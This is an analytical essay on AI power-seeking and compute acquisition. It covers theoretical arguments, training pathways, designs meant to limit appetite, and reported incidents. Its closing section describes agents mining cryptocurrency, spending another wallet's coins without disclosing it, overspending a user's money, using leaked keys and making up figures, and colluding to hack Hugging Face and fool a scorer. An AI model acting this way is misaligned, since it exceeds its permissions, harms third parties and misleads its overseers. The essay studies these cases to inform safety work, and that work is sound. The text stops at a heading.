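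These results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Proving this for compute would require showing that the outcomes an AI could reach with more chips include a copy of those it could reach without them. That seems plausible if the chips are free, but less clear if the AI has to borrow against everything it owns to pay for them.

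The theorems also assume a finite world and an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks involve hidden information and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but do not prove it. Their count also gives every reassigned goal the same weight, although they acknowledge that some may be more likely than others to arise in practice.

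Even within this setting, an action that leads to less power can be the better one for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can raise it even when another action is better for most goals. For example, an AI asked to translate a letter would finish sooner by simply translating it than by first acquiring a data centre.

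### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks these theorems fall short of what people use them to support, because proving that most goals favour avoiding shutdown does not establish that AIs would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Even if an AI could keep its options open by taking as many resources as possible, he argues, it may not value those options enough to cause a catastrophe. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

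In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is best under most reward functions. If that conclusion is right, Dreamland offers an easy way to make AIs safe. One could reject the conclusion because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but that means giving up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

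The same problem would affect a theorem about compute. A thousand chips can run a vast number of combinations of programs, and someone could treat each combination as a separate state. By that count, almost every goal would favour having the chips. But if the AI only wants to translate a letter, nearly all those combinations are equally useless to it. Counting states can't show that the chips lead to outcomes that matter to the AI, which a convincing argument has to do.

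Thorstad also doubts that reassigned goals reveal much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. These values could be swapped, but he does not think luck is why his are not. Similarly, people who train an AI do not choose its goals by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, calls this problem "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, but the question is how AIs will behave given the choices designers actually make.

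The earlier paper also describes a "wise fool problem", which is that many arguments imagine an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. Bostrom would answer that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an AI might understand those reasons and not care. Thorstad accepts that someone could make this case, but says they have to argue for it rather than assume it. His own evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

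Thorstad's objections are much stronger against catastrophic power-seeking than against ordinary compute-seeking, because an AI can ask for another server without disregarding human life. The objections are consistent with an AI that often tries to get more compute but stops when getting it would hurt someone.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney accepts that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions, and he tries to prove something more general. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. He measures power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that the agent can bring about. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it random preferences. Each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

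One of Tarsney's results applies to compute. If a resource lets an agent improve on every prospect it had before, whichever outcomes it wants to make more likely, then an agent with almost any preferences will choose to have that resource and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney names compute, money and energy as resources that might work like this, but he warns that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that a resource would help with every possible goal. Most real choices give up some options to gain others.

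When they do, the agent's preferences can determine which option looks more powerful. Tarsney proves this with a pair of options that works for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

An agent that is content with any outcome except one scores 1 with the first option and 5/6 with the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that wants only one particular outcome scores 1/3 with the first option and 1/2 with the second, so it chooses the second. An AI could face a similar choice between a backup data centre and a faster main one. An observer who knew only that the AI seeks compute could not predict which it would pick.

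Tarsney's claim that the thesis predicts more when near-absolute power is within reach follows from how much the AI would gain. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it wants if it does nothing, and nothing if it tries to gain power and fails. If success would raise its expected achievement only to 63%, the attempt is worthwhile only when the risk of failure is below about 5%. If success would raise it to 99%, the AI should accept a risk of up to about 39%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why an AI might not try to acquire a few extra servers if it would lose everything if its operators caught it.

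An AI might also dislike the act of seeking power itself, as a person might dislike asking for money. Tarsney admits that a strong enough aversion could outweigh any instrumental reason. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so such agents might still lean towards power on balance. AI developers know more than this because they can train an aversion into their systems, though it is harder to know whether the training has worked.

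Tarsney and Thorstad disagree partly about how much proof to require. Thorstad wants a strong argument before anyone accepts a claim as strong as catastrophic power-seeking. Tarsney, replying to a different worry, says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to cause concern. Both positions are reasonable. If no one can show that AIs would probably seek compute whatever the consequences, that is little evidence that the chance is small.

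### How training could lead to compute-seeking

None of these models includes training, which shapes the behaviour of real AI systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason why training might encourage power-seeking even if developers try to prevent it. Seeking power often helps a system achieve useful results, which developers reward. If they penalize the power-seeking they notice, they may reward a system for seeking power discreetly.

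Suppose a developer trains an AI to write software and rewards it when its programs pass a set of tests. In some training runs, the AI takes over an idle server, tries more versions of its program and passes more tests. The reward makes it more likely to take over servers in future. If reviewers catch and penalize only half of these takeovers, the AI may learn to prefer the kind they miss. This can happen without anyone giving the AI a goal at random, which partly answers Thorstad's complaint about designer neutrality. But the answer depends on the training. The AI has little chance to learn the habit if it never has access to a spare server or if reviewers catch nearly every takeover.

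An AI could also come to seek compute through a habit unrelated to hardware. Suppose developers train a language model to look up information whenever that would help it answer a question. A user then asks it to collect every fact it can find about physics and keeps it running for weeks. The model bases each new step on the text it has already produced, which now consists almost entirely of searches, so it keeps searching and increasingly disregards the limits its developers set. Eventually it works out that more machines would let it search faster, and it breaks into other computers to use them.

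Most of this story requires no grand final goal and no perfect planner. The last step, breaking into a computer, is harder to explain because it is very different from searching, and a model that continues a pattern of searches should produce more searches. To break in, the model has to reason about what would help it find information and then act on the answer. The habit might also disappear when the user closes the session, unless the model has saved its notes or copied itself elsewhere.

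## When an AI would stop wanting more compute

An AI that has come to seek extra machines, by whatever route, still has to give something up for each one, such as money, time or its operators' trust. If it weighs that cost against the gain, it will buy compute only up to its stopping point, where the next unit is worth just its price. Let B(C) be the value the AI gets from C units of compute, and p the price of a unit on the same scale. The AI stops where

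B′(C) = p

B′(C) is the marginal value of compute. The rule assumes that each unit adds less value than the one before. If a training run is worthless until it is complete, the AI has to compare the run's total value with its total cost, and it may buy either all the compute the run needs or none.

### The resource balance principle

This rule is one application of Omohundro's resource balance principle, which also covers how an agent should divide what it already has. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) derives the principle by considering a computer that has to run two programs as quickly as possible in a fixed amount of space. A program usually runs faster with more space, because it can store answers instead of recomputing them, but each addition helps less than the last. Total running time is shortest when a little more space would save the same amount of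 time in either program. Otherwise the computer could save time by moving space to the program that would benefit more.

Suppose the first program takes 100/s seconds when it has s units of space, and the second takes 400/s. With 30 units in total, the best division gives 10 to the first and 20 to the second, and one more unit would save about a second in either program. If the computer can buy more space at a price equivalent to half a second per unit, it should buy about 12 units, because after that another unit would save only about as much time as it costs.

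Omohundro applies the same reasoning to thinking. An agent could think about what to do, then think about how to think about it, and so on, but at some point acting has a higher expected value than more thinking. An agent can still want a great many resources while balancing them perfectly, and Omohundro expects such systems to make every atom and joule count towards their goals.

### Two agents with limited goals

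How much compute an agent buys depends on how fast the value of each additional unit falls. For example, two AIs might each have a best possible outcome worth V. One, the predictor, wants to predict text as accurately as possible, and its shortfall from perfection shrinks with compute at the slow rate that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models. The other, the prover, wants a single proof, and each unit of compute cuts its remaining chance of failure by 63%.

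Predictor: B(C) = V(1 − C^(−0.05))

Prover: B(C) = V(1 − e^(−C))

Setting the marginal value equal to the price gives the two stopping points:

Predictor: 0.05V × C^(−1.05) = p, so C = (0.05V/p)^(1/1.05)

Prover: V × e^(−C) = p, so C = ln(V/p)

| Price of one unit | Units the predictor buys | Share of V it reaches | Units the prover buys | Share of V it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V/10^4 | 370 | 26% | 9.2 | 99.99% |
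| V/10^6 | 29,900 | 40% | 13.8 | 99.9999% |
| V/10^7 | 268,000 | 46% | 16.1 | over 99.9999% |
| V/10^12 | 15 billion | 69% | 27.6 | over 99.9999% |

When the price of compute falls tenfold, from V/10^6 to V/10^7, the predictor buys nine times as much and the prover buys 2.3 more units. The predictor's total spending falls slightly, from 3.0% of V to 2.7%.

A bounded goal does not by itself make demand for compute small. Neither AI can ever get more than V, but the predictor would need 10^20 units to reach 90% of V. The prover's demand is small because it gets nearly everything it wants from the first few units. An unbounded goal does not guarantee large demand either. An AI that gained V/10^7 from every unit, without end, would buy nothing at a price of V/10^6 per unit, but would buy everything on offer if the price dropped below V/10^7.

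An AI with both goals would buy the sum of the two amounts, which is almost the same as what the predictor buys alone. This supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that one goal an AI can't fully satisfy is enough to make it want everything that remains. The goal that is hardest to satisfy dominates the AI's demand, but the AI still stops buying compute at some point if the price is above zero.

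An AI whose goal is capped can still gamble for more resources if the cap is very high. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, considers AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, the AI prefers getting that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting the whole universe. But if n copies would take the whole universe, it prefers the gamble.

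If n is much larger still, the AI may care most about the small chance that physics allows access to far more resources than anyone knows of. A 10^−20 chance of making 10^200 copies outweighs anything it could do with ordinary matter. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and doubling its resources would probably not double its chance of a discovery. Salamon concludes that the drive to acquire resources is general but "sublinear", meaning that the value of resources grows more slowly than their amount.

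### Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with no one to impress would have reason to seek more compute than it needs to run its own mind, because advanced technology would make further resources both more useful and much easier to acquire. His main example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. Once an AI had launched one successful probe, the copies could colonize much of the observable universe without the AI contributing any more resources.

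In his view, even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe. It could build computers elsewhere to work out better ways of using the planet, and surround the planet with ever stronger defences. He thinks this might continue, "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns", until the expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach.

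Whether falling costs lead an AI to keep acquiring compute depends on how steeply the returns decline. Each tenfold fall in price multiplies the predictor's demand by nine, so a long series of price falls would lead it to expand to other stars. The prover would not want even 1,000 units until the price fell to about V/10^434. An agent like the prover keeps acquiring compute indefinitely only if the price is zero, or so close to zero that nothing else the agent could do is worth more.

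Bostrom argues that an agent which discounts the future would not eventually lose interest in gaining resources. Resources gained in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it now, but the resources spent on a future probe are discounted by the same factor. If a probe uses 1 unit of resources and returns 5 units after a century, then at a discount rate of 1% a year those 5 units are worth 1.85 at launch, and the agent sends the probe. At 2% they are worth 0.69, and it doesn't. Each result is the same whether the launch is today or a hundred million years away.

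This reply is correct, but it shows only that discounting gives an agent no reason to stop once it has started. A high enough discount rate can still keep it from starting. Bostrom himself lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might not develop some technology.

One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if nothing else the AI could do is worth more, it keeps checking and acquiring resources for further checks.

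The AI stops soon if each check has even a tiny downside. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt, and each check removes nine-tenths of the doubt that remains. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty and the second adds 0.09. If each check requires a machine that the AI takes without permission, and each theft carries a one-in-a-billion risk that someone finds out and destroys the paperclips, the AI stops after seven checks. An eighth would add slightly less certainty than it risked. The checks may also share a fault, such as a miscalibrated camera, and repeating them would then not remove all of the doubt.

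Bostrom limits his claim to cases where there is "no relevant cost" to the agent. That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because an AI that cares only about paperclips does not mind using up electricity or money unless doing so could leave it with fewer paperclips. An AI that faced no opposition might therefore have no reason to stop acquiring compute. Today nearly every large computer has an owner who pays for its power and may notice a stranger's program, so an AI that took one over would run some risk.

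### Designs meant to limit appetite

Researchers have proposed several ways to build AIs that want less. One of the simplest is satisficing, in which the AI accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If "good enough" means 90% of V, the prover needs only 2.3 units of compute, but the predictor needs 10^20. At a price of V/10^6 per unit, the predictor would buy only 29,900 units if it weighed each unit's value against its cost. A satisficer with an ambitious target can therefore want more compute than an AI that maximizes value minus cost.

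A modest target does not rule out extravagant plans. An AI that needs to finish a report by Friday could do so on its own laptop or by seizing a data centre, and a pure satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets its target, has no reason to prefer the laptop. If its operators plan to switch it off on Thursday, the only plans that meet the target may be ones that prevent the shutdown.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that moves further away from maximizing. The project aims to do without a utility function, the numerical score an agent uses to rank outcomes, partly because there may be no such score that would make a powerful AI behave morally. Such an AI would have no curve B(C) from which to calculate a stopping point, so its designers would have to work out its demand for compute from its decision rule or from tests.

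#### Quantilization

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's design for a "quantilizer". She proposed it because an AI's goal may leave out things its operators care about. An AI told to make money on the stock market, for example, might cause a crash. A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as things people have done in the same situation. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

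Suppose we have records of how 1,000 engineers dealt with a slow program. Fifty rented more servers, one used another department's machines without permission, and the rest improved the code or waited. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 responses, so it can't choose any action more than ten times as often as the engineers did. It therefore rents servers at most 50% of the time and uses the other department's machines at most 1% of the time.

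The limit applies to each decision, so the risk builds up. Over 100 such jobs, a 1% chance each time becomes a 63% chance of at least one unauthorized use. A smaller q gives better plans but weaker protection. At q = 0.001, the AI always picks the single best action in the records, which might be the unauthorized one. Ordinary behaviour may also include acquiring a lot of hardware, especially if the records come from AI companies. According to Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

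#### Penalties on side effects

A designer could also subtract points for the AI's impact on the world. A penalty on each unit of compute works like a higher price. If the penalty raises the effective price from V/10^6 to V/10^4, the predictor's purchase falls from 29,900 units to 370, and the prover's falls from 13.8 to 9.2. The penalty most reduces the purchases of the AI that would otherwise buy the most, which is what a designer would want.

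It is hard to decide what the penalty should count. If it covers only chips under the AI's control, the AI can avoid it by paying a contractor to run its programs. If it covers every change in the world, it discourages the AI from doing anything useful, such as curing a disease. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) treats defining low impact and keeping the AI useful as the two main challenges. For the second, it suggests carefully chosen loopholes that let a low-impact AI have one specific large effect. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

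#### Risk aversion

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs so that money and compute have diminishing marginal value for them. The suggested utility function is the prover's curve with wealth in place of compute:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The purpose is to make an AI with bad goals cheap to bargain with. Suppose such an AI thinks that if it rebels, it has a 50% chance of winning the universe and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay what they promised.

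If the AI valued resources in proportion to their amount, the developers would have to offer it nearly the whole universe at those odds. With α = 0.01, the universe is worth at most 1 to it, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about 394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

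An AI with this kind of risk aversion would still accept free and safe compute, because the curve never stops rising, but it would risk less to get more. The proposal fails if the AI is almost certain its rebellion would succeed, because no payment can be worth more than 1. Too much risk aversion can also make the AI prefer small thefts it is likely to get away with. With α = 0.01, it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. With α = 1, it steals the $10. A designer who set α too high might get an AI that never attempted a takeover but regularly stole small amounts of compute, such as an hour on somebody else's server.

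Experiments suggest that training can produce something like this preference. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character for whom "money, compute, and other assets have steeply diminishing marginal utility". They gave the description to one copy of each of four language models from the Qwen and Gemma families, then trained a second copy, which could not see the description, to respond as the first would. They later tested for risk aversion using choices between options with stated odds, which the training questions had left out. For example, an AI with α = 0.01 should value a coin flip for $100 at about $38.

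Both Gemma models learned to choose about as well as the copies that had the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. The Gemma models also applied the preference to choices about hours of chip time. This is a fairly modest generalization, since the description mentioned compute and some training questions were about how to divide it.

The results differed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, for instance by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely". The best-trained Qwen models then made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original test. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. These were choices in imagined situations, so they are only weak evidence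 of what a model would do in a real task.

The preference also might not last in a much more capable system. Thornley and MacAskill think an AI with this utility function would have no reason to change it on reflection. But in the forum discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, the author replying to critics is unsure whether training can make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse in unfamiliar situations. The hope is that somewhat weaker AIs would be easier to train this way and could help with the stronger ones.

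Salamon instead suggests limiting how far ahead an AI cares. An AI that wanted only the next second's reward would not plan to escape or acquire a data centre, because either would take longer than a second. But if the AI measured time by a clock, it might tamper with the clock.

### Saving resources to compute later

An agent that wants a lot of computing done may still have reason to wait. Suppose a job would take ten years on an AI's present machines, but better software cuts the computing it requires 3.2-fold a year, Tadepalli's estimate for running a model at a fixed test score. If the AI can't change software partway through, it should wait two years and then do the job in one.

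Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) make a similar argument about the whole future of the universe in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They suggest that astronomers may see no aliens because advanced civilizations have gathered energy and matter and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

The argument rests on Landauer's limit, the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information:

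E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasure by keeping all its intermediate results and then running its steps backwards, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. At the universe's current background temperature of about 3 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), each erasure takes at least 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background will reach its final temperature of roughly 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. A joule will then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures, and since the universe will get no colder, an AI will have no reason to delay its computing any longer.

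The gain could be smaller in practice. After about 270 billion years, quantum effects would cause more errors than heat, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an agent might reasonably start computing then. By that time, each joule would support about 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

On these assumptions, an agent could want resources very much and still use hardly any compute for a trillion years. It might not need many resources either. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy at the end of the wait, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today. An agent with a bounded goal could therefore stay where it is and wait, though a more expansive civilization might arrive first.

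The agent also has to be extremely patient, because a 10^30-fold gain after 1.4 trillion years is worth the wait only if the agent discounts the future by less than about one part in 20 billion a year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that it could switch itself off so that the wait would seem like an instant. This may answer the objection about impatience, but the agent could still lose its store while switched off, and a one-in-20-billion chance of that each year would cancel the entire gain. A commenter in *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy* adds that an AI might need the results of its computing early to help it control what happens later.

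The physics has a more serious problem. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that erasing a bit fundamentally uses up one bit of negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder. Under Landauer's limit, the energy needed to erase a bit depends on the background temperature only if the computer has to release its waste heat into the background, and it could use something else instead.

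For example, a civilization with a hot tank and a cold tank can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use the engine to erase bits by moving their disorder into the cold tank. This works until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on the tanks, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. The universe today is full of such temperature differences, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that nobody has a reason to wait before they have taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every such difference.

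Waiting would pay after that, when the only difference left was between the civilization's matter and the sky. The number of bits it could erase would then be proportional to

r − 1 − ln r

where r is the temperature of its matter divided by that of the sky. Using the difference when r is 2 gives 0.31, while waiting until r is 10 gives 6.7, about 22 times as much. But a civilization that still had matter to claim could avoid even this wait. It could use the matter to build a large insulated box, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and treat the box as another tank. The cooling of the universe therefore gives an agent an additional reason to take control of matter, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless to it.

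Bennett and colleagues had to build their own model of the effect because the original paper did not specify one, and they leave open whether a more realistic model of the cosmos would still give any reason to wait. Their central point follows from standard thermodynamics and does not depend on those details. It removes the main reason to delay for an agent that wants as much computation as possible, and strengthens the reason to expand.

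Agents with other goals would gain much less from waiting, even if the 10^30-fold saving were real. If the price started at V/10^6, the saving would raise the prover's demand only from 13.8 units to 83, while the predictor's demand would grow by a factor of about 4 × 10^28.

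## What AI systems have done to get resources so far

Several AI agents have already taken computing power, money or access that nobody gave them. If an agent takes something that helps with its task and stops when the task is done, it resembles the prover in the previous section, whose demand for compute soon levels off. If it keeps taking more, it looks more like the machine in Minsky's story. If the taking never helped with the task, the cause may be a habit from training or an accident.

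The agent's motive also matters. Money can buy compute, and compute can earn money or raise a test score, so people can easily mistake one motive for another.

### ROME and the mining GPUs

Teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source AI agent for programming, and described it in a December 2025 technical report, *Let It Flow*. During training, ROME attempted tasks inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems, and received rewards for good results.

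During training, an AI agent used some of the GPUs (the chips on which developers train most AI models) to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team discovered this after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like mining, and some looked like attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The times of the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent had also opened a remote-access channel to an outside computer.

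Nobody had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while training it by trial and reward. The phrase is odd for the mining, because the team doesn't say what goal the coins would have helped with. The mining also turned compute into money at the expense of the agent's development, since it took GPUs away from training.

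The mining may simply have been random exploration. Training by trial and reward depends on the model trying varied actions, some of them useless. A language model has probably read many guides to mining with spare GPUs, and it might occasionally follow one when given access to a machine that has them. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded episodes. At a rate of one in 100,000, chosen here only for illustration, a million episodes would contain about ten cases of mining. The irregular timing of the alerts fits this explanation slightly better than the idea that mining earned rewards, because rewarded behaviour should have become more common. However, the firewall may have missed some of the mining, so the alerts may not show its true timing.

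Several kinds of evidence could decide between the two readings:

- **How often the agent mined as training went on.** A rising rate per episode would suggest that rewards were reinforcing the mining. A flat rate, similar to that of the model before this training, would suggest exploration.
- **What rewards those episodes earned.** If they scored no better than others, the agent had no opportunity to learn that mining paid.
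- **Where the coins went.** An agent that sent them to an account it controlled and later tried to spend them would be hard to explain by chance.
- **Whether mining depended on the task.** The team could give the agent some tasks that money would help with and others that it wouldn't.

The team says it analysed its logs statistically, but it reports no counts, rewards or wallet details for the incident and doesn't say whether the mining stopped when a task ended. The developers checked the case themselves, and they had good reason to look hard for an outside attacker before blaming their own agent. This makes it fairly credible that the agent started the mining, though it remains unclear why.

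### Test coins from a stranger's wallet

The purpose is much clearer in a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the company had asked a research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The work included putting programs called smart contracts onto Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network, and paying a fee in test coins, which have no real value. OpenAI had not given the model any coins, or permission to spend coins from accounts it found.

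The model struggled to finish the job within its instructions. It then looked for accounts that anyone could open because their recovery phrases were public, checked 362 addresses and chose one with enough coins to pay the fee. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's written reasoning, which considered whether using the coins was ethical and then concluded that they were "effectively abandoned". The model paid the fee and reported that the task was complete. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* notes that it didn't report where the coins had come from.

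The model was seeking money and, in a small way, compute, since the fee pays for other people's computers to run the program. The coins were directly useful for its task, and the published accounts don't describe it taking more once it could pay the fee. OpenAI investigated the case itself and did not discover what had happened on 26 June until 25 September, almost three months later.

This is a good example of an instrumental goal. The model worked out what it needed to get past an obstacle and went to get it. However, the case is weak evidence about whether an AI would go on acquiring resources without limit, because the model needed only one fee and extra coins would have been useless. It is also weak evidence about theft of anything valuable, because the model correctly judged that the coins were worthless and might have behaved differently with real money. OpenAI worries that the model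 substituted its own judgement about harm for the owner's permission.

Nobody has reported a follow-up that runs the same task many times with a funded wallet. If the model still looked for other people's accounts, its behaviour would be due more to habit than to a lack of money.

### Paying for more compute

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, an unconfirmed post on OpenAI's user forum, describes something closer to an AI getting more compute for its own work. In July 2026, a user divided a large batch of image and video analysis among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a subscription with a usage limit, and the user told each one to keep working until its share was complete. The user banned use of the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's pay-per-use service, having no plan to use it. When one session reached its limit, it wrote a program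 to continue the work through that service and ran up a bill of $453 in a day.

If the story is accurate, the agent sought compute to help it finish the batch. The instructions gave it a natural place to stop, at the end of the batch, but if it gave no weight to the user's money, it had little reason to stop sooner.

Some unauthorized spending has nothing to do with gaining resources. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen and had them delivered for a total of $31.43 without getting the required approval, and it gained nothing it could use for another purpose.

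Agents have also sought information through unauthorized access. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had to look up earnings figures. It searched for access keys other people had left exposed online and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that other OpenAI models, told to look up public data, broke into live systems and took records that were not public.

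### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent passes an exercise by retrieving a "flag", a secret piece of data supposed to prove it broke into the target program. According to early accounts and Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*, the agents broke in to steal the answers.

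METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them exercises that faults in the benchmark had made impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, which served as the answers, without breaking into anything, so they had little need to steal them.

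The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags, so instead of simply submitting them, they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping that records of other test runs would show how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not set up the check they expected, and as far as METR could tell, the flags they already had would have passed.

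The agents took computing resources along the way. Thubron reports that they used accounts on four outside services, one to relay their traffic and another to store data. According to METR, they also used a cloud sandbox, mainly to reach the internet. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. METR sorted the assignments that one leading coordinator gave to other agents into six groups, and most concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate. None was an effort to get more chips for the agents' own reasoning, which would not have helped because the exercise was impossible.

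So the agents mostly sought a better score. They looked for information that would help them get it, and used some borrowed computing to find that information. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the attack faded after many of their runs ended on 12 July and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI took about another week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

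Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as each one trying to raise its own score. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR attributes this wide participation partly to a general inclination to help other agents. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

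METR had better access than outsiders usually get, but its investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they say were often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and their remit didn't include how training led it to behave this way.

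The finding about motive rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not be what caused them to act, but their actions also support it. Agents seeking only the answers would have had much less reason to keep going once they could calculate the flags. Many also researched how to alter the records of their actions, and in the cases METR saw, their stated reason was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people.

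OpenAI seems to read the incident similarly. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses it under reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and under a tendency to use unintended tools. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies have partly blamed such incidents on exercises that were too hard or impossible.

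The writer Cal Newport gave a less dramatic account in July, before METR published its findings. He described the system as a coding tool that was doing a hacking exercise, using a model without the usual guardrails against hacking. This explains why the agents were willing and able to hack, but not why they attacked a company that wasn't one of their targets.

| Case | What the agent took | What it seems to have sought | Did it help with the task? | Who investigated |
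|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training GPUs | Money, or nothing in particular | No | The developers |
| Test wallet | Test coins | Money for a fee | Yes | OpenAI |
| Codex | $453 of paid computing | Compute | Yes | The user |
| Earnings figures | Access keys | Information | No, the model still failed | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | Accounts, a cloud sandbox, private data | A better score | No, the scorer was never fooled | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR with Redwood |

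Only the Codex agent obtained more compute to use on its own work, and that case has the weakest source.

### How often it happens

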